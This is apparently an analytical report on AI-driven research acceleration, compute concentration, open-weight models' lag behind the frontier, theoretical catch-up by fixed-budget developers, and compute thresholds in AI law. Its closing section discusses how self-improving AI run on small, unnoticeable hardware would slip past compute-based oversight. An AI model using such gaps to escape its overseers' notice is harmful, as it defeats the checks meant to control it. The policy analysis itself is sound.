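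Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The models improved on this test, but that doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when a person had chosen badly.

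Anthropic also argues that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly. If so, a university with the same AI researchers but far fewer chips would make much slower progress.

OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A chart of OpenAI's data in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI reported in November that this figure had reached $2,400 at list prices. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days, as much as many researchers' salaries.

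This growth affects the calibration in two ways. A larger share of spending on AI implies that more capable models now contribute more to research. It also means that research effort is growing more than threefold a year, which lowers the return to research unless methods improve faster too.

### METR's findings in November

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research with unusually good access to the company. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Another of METR's main conclusions, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that there was no sign yet of a bottleneck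 or of strongly diminishing returns.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to become valuable enough in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Tom Davidson, who co-authored the 2025 report, also expects full automation sooner than he did before, but in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) he treats whether an explosion would follow as a separate question. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck, but not a bottleneck that appears later, when AI has multiplied research labour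 many times over.

Even the first part of that conclusion is uncertain, because Anthropic was buying more compute during this period, so its progress doesn't show what the same AI researchers could have done with a constant number of chips. Doubling the speed of research once also isn't enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

METR's other study that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested publicly available models and reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. In METR's original results, the length of tasks that frontier models could complete, measured by the time people need for them, doubled every four months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains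 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

These results fit Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, and so speed up its own development, without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. Its progress could also stall if going further required the kind of judgement that METR's models lacked.

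### When revenue buys more compute

So far the calculations have held compute constant. In practice, a better AI model brings in more revenue, which its developer can spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this to their economic model as a second feedback loop, so the whole system can accelerate even if better methods alone aren't enough to make it do so.

With their estimates, the research loop contributes 0.59 and the revenue loop has to supply the remaining 0.41. If the developer spends extra revenue only on training compute, and each 1 per cent rise in revenue buys 1 per cent more new chips, revenue needs to rise by 0.41/6.5, or about 6 per cent, for each ECI point. Spending some of the money on experiments and running AI researchers would strengthen the loop and lower the required rise.

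Suppose three developers each improve their model by one point, and that this raises sales by 6 per cent for those that sell their model. A company with $10 billion in revenue gets another $600 million a year to spend, and a company with $10 million gets $600,000. A university that gives its model away gets no extra money, so for its improvement to sustain itself, each one-point gain has to lead to more than one further point through research alone.

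The condition is therefore easier to meet for a developer that can keep buying compute than for one with a fixed budget. Sakana AI hopes self-improvement will free smaller developers from competing on compute, but the revenue loop makes compute grow faster at the companies that already sell the most AI. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic has been securing more compute because demand for its models is growing rapidly.

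The size of this effect is hard to estimate from the companies' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues say AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending. Investors may invest because they expect a better model, so spending can rise before revenue does. Spending can also fall quickly if investors change their minds.

A limited supply of chips may also slow the loop. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that growing compute fast enough to continue scaling would require "dramatic economic changes". If the supply stopped growing, a large company could get more compute only by outbidding other users, and frontier developers as a group would have to make progress with a fixed amount.

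## Who holds the compute and how far the others trail

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI has also put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent, so the rise is more certain than the exact share. Google alone has about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies combined own just over 5 per cent, and their share has been falling.

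Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its count on the revenue that chip companies report, then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought the chips. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds on 8-bit numbers, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Top speed is an imperfect guide to how useful a chip is. The count also includes chips that nobody has installed yet and leaves out those smuggled into China, probably over 100,000 in 2024.

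### Owners and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and the ownership data credit those chips to the cloud companies. Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use, because they also need chips to choose advertisements and, in Google's case, to rent out. Epoch AI has estimated what the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
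| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. On those estimates, OpenAI used 11 to 15 per cent of working compute, and the five together used 38 to 51 per cent. Epoch AI thinks the combined share was probably under half.

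Much of the remaining compute runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' language models and open-weight models. Universities can rent compute, but usually from the same few owners. By May 2026, the price of an hour on a GPU had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year. The leaders' share is also growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples every year, they will have 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five.

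### How far behind the others are

Most of the best open-weight models come from developers with much less compute than the leaders, which makes them a natural experiment in how much compute matters. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Epoch AI measures the lag with its capabilities index, the ECI, and lists results for narrower skills in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers can't see. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested hacking ability, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

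| Test | Lag of the best open-weight models |
| --- | --- |
| ECI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, UK institute, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Checking furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months |

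The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public benchmarks overstate how capable open-weight models are, perhaps because developers tune these models to well-known tests. A four-month lag means only that the best open-weight model matches the best closed model of four months ago. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that how long a trailing developer will need to reach today's frontier is a separate and harder question.

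At 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a gap of 8 points is equivalent to 3.4 times less compute. That is much smaller than the gap in spending. Two models in Epoch AI's data make the same point:

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | OpenAI | Moonshot, in Beijing |
| Release | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Training compute | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
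| ECI | 150.0 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 was trained with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute, which alone should have put it 16 points lower. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, its later release should have recovered about 3 of those points. The expected gap was therefore more than 12 points, but the actual gap was less than 2. This implies that Moonshot's training was about five times as efficient as ordinary progress would predict. The figure is rough because Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative and both scores could be off by several points.

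DeepSeek comes closer to a developer on a fixed budget. Its R1 model of May 2025 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total to train and scored 142.2. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 146.5. DeepSeek therefore gained 4 points in six months with hardly any more training compute, though we don't know how much compute its experiments used. Its gap to the frontier grew from 5 points (R1 against OpenAI's o3) to 7 points (V3.2 against Google's Gemini 3 Pro), but that change is well within the margin of error.

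The latest open-weight models come from more varied developers. The French company Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. According to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

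Chips alone don't put a company at the frontier. Amazon owns more compute than all Chinese companies combined, yet a Chinese start-up's model did better than Amazon's. However, Amazon was aiming for a cheap model, and we don't know how much of its compute it used for this one.

### Chinese developers and the supply of chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips were inside. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's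 largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 by early 2028.

China has plenty of electricity, so its compute is limited mainly by chips. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and its chips also provide less compute per gigabyte. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

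But Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which the ownership figures don't include. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) forecasts about 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies owned about 1 million at the end of 2025, so by either estimate renting adds a great deal to what they have.

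On 19 November 2026, the US government moved to restrict this. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop companies from using remote computing to get round its limits on chip exports, as BIS (2026) explains. Under the new rule, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details:

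- The limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.
- Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue the service.
- Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless the user is an American company.

A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of top speed, that many chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 in a little over five months, but they couldn't also run the experiments that a new model requires.

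Moonshot rents its training compute and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

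Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose Moonshot's models are always four months behind on the day they come out. Its newest model would be seven months behind on average with a release every six months, and ten months behind with a release every year. Other Chinese developers could fill some of the gap, unless they have the same problem. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

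### Why the followers have stayed so close

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the short lag shows data is the main source of progress. He says a follower can easily collect data from a rival's public service through distillation, but not the settings, training tricks and small design changes that the rival's engineers use. If progress came mainly from those, he argues, catching up would be harder than it has been.

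Distillation does seem to save a lot of compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* weighs the patchy evidence and concludes that it probably saves several-fold. It doesn't take much text, either. About 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How much a student learns depends on its size and on the subject:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
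| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's ability on the mathematics test but little of it on the science questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. So distillation can look much more powerful on one benchmark than it is overall. Developers also still need to do their own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well in many situations.

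The best recent evidence for Patel's view comes from Z.ai. The company planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay it. If so, Z.ai was relying on its rivals' models. However, this account comes from a single anonymous source, who also expects the chip rule to cause further delay.

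Patel's argument also assumes that methods are hard to copy, and they often aren't. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier developer pulls ahead with a new approach, the others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance. We'd expect a short lag whether followers copy data, methods or both.

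Distillation is still the better explanation of why followers need less compute than the leaders did. DeepSeek and the leaders can read each other's papers, so published methods help both, but only a follower gains much by learning from a stronger model. Kimi K2.5's score implies a fivefold gain in efficiency, which is about what Epoch AI expects from distillation, although we can't tell how Moonshot achieved it.

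Rented compute explains how Chinese developers could run the experiments and training they still needed with so few chips in the country. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in total compute between Chinese and American developers hasn't changed much, and that the gap in capability has stayed similar for that reason. Chinese demand for rented chips appears to have been large. After the new rule, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 was 7 per cent lower in late November than at the end of October.

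If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, we won't know which measure caused it, because American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted rented chips. All three routes depend on others with greater scale, since a follower needs a stronger model to learn from, a laboratory with the resources to discover new methods, or a company with chips to rent out.

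### Frontier performance on a gaming card

Individuals get frontier performance slightly later than companies do. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year. A summary by Longterm Wiki says that one RTX 5090, a gaming card that costs about $2,500, could run models that scored as well on three tests as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Two of the tests consist of academic questions, and the third is a vote on which of two chatbots gives the better answer. None of them measures performance on the long tasks that AI researchers do.

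Running a model takes far less compute than making a better one. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, or under a second on an RTX 4090 at full speed (moving the parameters in and out of memory makes it slower in practice). Developers have recently trained open-weight models on about 20 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, which would be 12 trillion tokens for a model of this size. Training on that much text would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more than 800 years on the same card.

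The owner of a gaming card can still improve the model's prompts and scaffold, or adjust its parameters slightly for a particular job. In the experiments described earlier, this kind of work produced real but limited gains. For a much better model, the owner normally has to wait for someone with a large cluster to release one. The card can also run only a few copies of a model at once, while a frontier developer can run thousands on the same problem.

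### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026).

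That makes 880,000 agent-hours, or a century of continuous work for one agent. OpenAI hasn't published the cost. Anthropic's automated researchers cost about $22 per agent-hour. At that rate, the search would have cost about $20 million, not counting model training. Few universities could spend that much on one problem.

A smaller effort might also have found the proof. Suppose the agents had worked independently and each had a one in 1,000 chance of finding it. Then 10,000 agents would have found it about ten times on average, and 1,000 agents would have had a 63 per cent chance of finding it. But 1,000 agents would have had only about a 10 per cent chance if each agent's chance was one in 10,000. We can't tell from one success which case is closer to the truth, and agents that share ideas are harder still to analyse.

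Scale may have made the result come sooner without being necessary for it. A hundred agents could do the same number of agent-hours in a year, as long as the work doesn't require thousands of them at once. They might need fewer hours, because each could build on what the others had already found, while thousands working at once are more likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

If the agents started with a good idea of the method, a smaller group with the same idea might also have succeeded. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

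In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*). Two people directing AI went further than OpenAI's 10,000 agents had, but they could learn from OpenAI's published proof and haven't said how much compute they used. To measure the effect of scale, someone would have to run the same model on the same unsolved problem several times each with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, and count how often each group solved it.

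## Whether a developer on a fixed budget catches up in theory

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier partly by renting compute abroad, but a university may have the same budget every year while frontier developers spend more and more. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the university's models would still end up almost as good as the best. They call models with a small, constant budget "meek".

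The argument for catching up combines two trends. Chips get cheaper and methods improve for everyone, so each year a fixed budget buys more effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain from better methods). Returns to compute also diminish, so the frontier developer's extra spending lowers its loss by less and less.

### The gap in loss

In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute. The unavoidable part cancels out when we compare two developers. If both start with the same compute, the gap after *t* years is:

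gap = R × [s^(−at) − (s × f)^(−at)]

R is the reducible loss at the start and *a* is the exponent of the scaling law. Shared progress multiplies everyone's effective compute by *s* each year, and the frontier developer also multiplies its spending by *f*. The paper sets *s* at about 3.9 (1.4 for hardware times 2.8 for methods), *f* at 3.6 and *a* at 0.155. This table uses similar values, with *s* = 4, *f* = 3, *a* = 0.154 and R = 1:

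| Years | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap | Gap in orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 1.47 |

The gap peaks after about three and a half years and then shrinks, even though by year ten the frontier developer spends 59,000 times as much as the developer on a fixed budget. The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.057 that researchers used before Chinchilla, the gap would peak after about nine years.

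A developer that starts far behind also catches up. If it started with a thousandth of the frontier's compute, it would be 0.65 behind at first and 0.11 behind after ten years.

A gap of 0.10 is still easy to detect. By the paper's formula, an ideal observer would need about 27 tokens of ordinary text to tell, with a 5 per cent chance of error, which model predicts it better.

The paper's data on real models are mixed. By 2025, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come close to the best models at any price. But those prices reflect the cost of running a model rather than training it. When Gundlach and colleagues used the size of open-weight models as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

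Users will probably catch up faster than developers. The paper assumes that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, so a user can run a model nine times as large each year for the same money. Training a model nine times as large on nine times as much text takes 81 times the compute, which someone other than the user has to pay for.

### It depends what you measure

Lynch told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long." A year later, Lynch and the other two joined a larger team that qualified this conclusion. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same two developers can converge on one measure while moving apart on another.

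In the last column of the table above, for example, the frontier developer's reducible loss is 1.2 times smaller than the fixed-budget developer's after one year and 5.4 times smaller after ten. By this ratio, the fixed-budget developer keeps falling further behind indefinitely.

Fogelson and colleagues prove two results about measures that never get worse with more compute. The first is that if a measure has an upper limit, the gap between the two developers eventually closes, because each developer's effective compute grows without limit and both approach the same highest value.

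The second result covers measures with no upper limit. Provided the measure grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. With the values in the example, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The natural logarithm of the fixed-budget developer's compute rises by 1.39 a year, and that of the frontier developer's by 2.48.
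2. After many years, the starting amounts hardly matter, and the ratio of the two logarithms settles at 1.79.
3. Taking logarithms again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference of 0.58.

On a measure equal to log log C, the frontier developer would therefore stay 0.58 ahead forever. On any other measure, the eventual gap is roughly 0.58 times the measure's rise per unit of log log C, so it closes only if that rise shrinks to zero.

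Very few unbounded measures that people care about grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.26 when compute (C) increases a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Exams, long jobs and games

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they converge. But the same improvement looks different if we count errors. Suppose that both developers' models start by making a mistake in 10 per cent of the steps in a job, that one mistake ruins the job, and that the error rate falls in proportion to reducible loss. If mistakes are independent, this is what happens (fixed budget first, then frontier):

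| Years | Errors per step | Success at 100-step jobs | Steps in a job with a 50% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5.3% / 3.2% | 0.4% / 4% | 13 / 21 |
| 10 | 1.2% / 0.2% | 30% / 80% | 58 / 318 |
| 20 | 0.14% / 0.005% | 87% / 99.5% | 495 / 14,600 |

By year ten, the two models are one percentage point apart on a single step but 50 points apart on a 100-step job. That gap also closes, because the success rate on a job of fixed length cannot exceed 100%. But the frontier developer's lead keeps growing when measured by the length of job the models can complete, which has no upper limit.

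Engineers often count reliability in "nines", where 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three. The number of nines has no upper limit either. In this example, the frontier developer halves its error rate every 1.8 years and the fixed-budget developer every 3.2 years.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, resembles the last column. Fogelson and colleagues projected it for a frontier developer and for one whose budget stays constant from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. With their settings, the gap in success rate on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026. On four-hour tasks it peaks at about 47 points just over a year later, but the gap in time horizon grows throughout.

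They describe these results as stylised. The projection uses a seven-month doubling time, which is longer than METR has measured since. Its fixed budget is also far from modest, because GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train.

Games show the same split. Ratings can be converted into strengths, where a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a low-budget program 1,000 and a high-budget program 10,000. The low-budget program beats the champion in 99.9 per cent of games and the high-budget program in 99.99 per cent, which is practically the same. But the high-budget program beats the low-budget one in 91 per cent of games.

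Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. That is enough for people who want a strong opponent, but not for anyone who needs to beat the best program. AI research probably includes both kinds of goal. A fixed-budget developer might eventually automate all the research tasks that people do today, but remain unable to complete the longest projects that frontier agents can.

### Old capabilities spread as new ones appear

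Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the largest, gets more capability from the same budget.

Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then a student could afford it, but companies with large budgets had moved on to better models.

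If shared progress divides the cost of training by four each year, a capability that first costs $1 billion to train costs $10 million after a little over three years and $1,000 after ten. By then, a company that still spends $1 billion has a million times as much effective compute as when it started. If the extra compute leads to new capabilities, the company gets them first, even if it never raises its budget. In practice, frontier developers raise their budgets, which widens their lead.

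This pattern fails where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. But a tiny advantage can be worth a lot in direct contests such as high-speed trading.

Pilz and colleagues adapted the two effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to learning from less data. More sample-efficient methods would therefore not automatically narrow the gap. A hospital could train a useful model on fewer records, but a company with far more data could use the same method to train a better one.

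### When progress is secret or favours large runs

The meek-models argument assumes that both developers benefit equally from better methods. But frontier developers keep some methods secret, and some of the most valuable published methods have probably saved much more compute in large runs than in small ones.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that neither problem changes the long-run result, as long as the fixed-budget developer keeps making some progress. It can greatly change how long the developer has to wait. This table keeps the frontier developer's effective compute growing 12-fold a year, as before, but reduces the other developer's share of the progress:

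| What the fixed-budget developer gets | Its yearly growth | Largest gap | Gap after 10 years | Years until the gap falls to 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shared progress | 4× | 0.21 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Cheaper chips and small-run gains of 1.5× a year | 2.1× | 0.42 | 0.30 | 20 |
| Cheaper chips only | 1.4× | 0.63 | 0.57 | 44 |

The middle row uses the rate of progress that researchers have found in small training runs, so it is probably the most realistic for a university that trains its own models from scratch. Catching up in 20 years isn't much use to an institution that wants to take part in AI research now. Distillation from a stronger model could make the wait much shorter.

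Mertens, Thompson and colleagues conclude that developers without growing access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. This is compatible with the meek-models argument, in which a developer can fall behind for years before catching up.

The argument also assumes that all the models learn to predict the same body of human text. As a model gets close to predicting it perfectly, there is less left to learn. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data remove this limit, because a model can move on to harder problems as it improves. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds in such cases. They also note that a very small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For instance, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model can predict text well overall and still be unable to add.

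### When only the leader can run the loop

Pilz and colleagues mention in a footnote that leading developers might use their best models as automated researchers to improve their own efficiency further. The frontier developer's effective compute might then grow much faster than 12-fold a year.

Even this wouldn't stop convergence on a measure with an upper limit, because the fixed-budget developer would still be approaching that limit. But if the loop took the leader's reducible loss almost to zero within a year, the gap would then be 0.81, and the other developer would need nine more years of shared progress to reduce it to 0.12.

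How far the follower falls behind also depends on how quickly it can learn from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does some research of its own and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by picking up the leader's knowledge. If both do research at a steady speed, the gap settles at:

(leader's speed − speed of follower's own research) / share of the gap closed each month

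Suppose the leader gains 3 points of capability a month, the follower's own research adds 1, and the follower also closes 10 per cent of the gap each month. The gap settles at 20 points, which puts the follower just under seven months behind. If a self-improvement loop doubles the leader's speed, the gap grows to 50 points, but the follower is still only about eight months behind. The lag stays below ten months however fast the leader goes.

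The lag can therefore stay short and stable, like that of open-weight models, while the gap in capability grows. A short lag also depends on knowledge continuing to spread. If the leader kept its best models and methods private and the follower closed only 5 per cent of the gap each month, the lag at the higher speed would double to almost 17 months. Gan sets the monthly share at 10.6 per cent to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but nobody has measured the real figure.

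RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a similar dynamic, in which early leads fade if technology spreads fast enough, but past a certain threshold, feedback between better AI, wider use and reinvestment makes even modest leads compound. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that recursive self-improvement could secure America's lead over China. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* questions whether it would.

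A small developer might also be able to run its own self-improvement loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a condition much like that of Cunningham and colleagues: improvements amplify themselves only if a reproduction number, like that of an epidemic, is above 1. In Burtsev's simplest model, more compute speeds up research without changing this number. A university and a frontier developer could then both have self-amplifying loops, but the university would fall further behind because its loop would run more slowly. Burtsev acknowledges that compute may also strengthen the feedback, in which case the university's reproduction number might not reach 1.

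Several small developers could still reach the threshold together. Suppose each of three has a reproduction number of 0.5 from its own work and gains another 0.3 from each of the other two's improvements. The group's number is then 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, so their joint progress amplifies itself, although none could achieve this alone. In Burtsev's simulations, closed laboratories with different reproduction numbers diverge in capability, while an open network of individually weaker ones moves fastest from human-level AI to far more capable systems. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, and we don't know whether real developers learn enough from each other's work to pass the threshold.

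## Safety if self-improvement needs little compute

A network of small developers that improve one another's AI would be much harder to oversee than a few companies with enormous data centres. The danger would depend on how many people could run a self-improving system, what each could do with it, and whether anyone else would notice.

### Why oversight relies on compute

Large clusters have few owners and are hard to hide, and regulators can measure compute before anyone knows what a new model can do. Epoch AI could estimate the size of Huawei's data centre from the cooling units on its roofs, but nobody could find a small server with eight H100s that way, because it uses only about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower.

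Several laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that three US states use a threshold ten times higher and apply their strictest rules only to companies with large revenues.

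| Law | Training compute | Revenue condition for the strictest duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | None | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | January 2027 |

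Developers above the EU threshold must test how their models behave under attack, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The American laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

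These thresholds are only a rough guide to danger. The 10²⁶ figure comes from a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for any of the definitions.

### What the thresholds would miss

Some models close to the frontier already fall below the compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the EU threshold, and that training GPT-5 took less than the American one. New York's original law also covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision.

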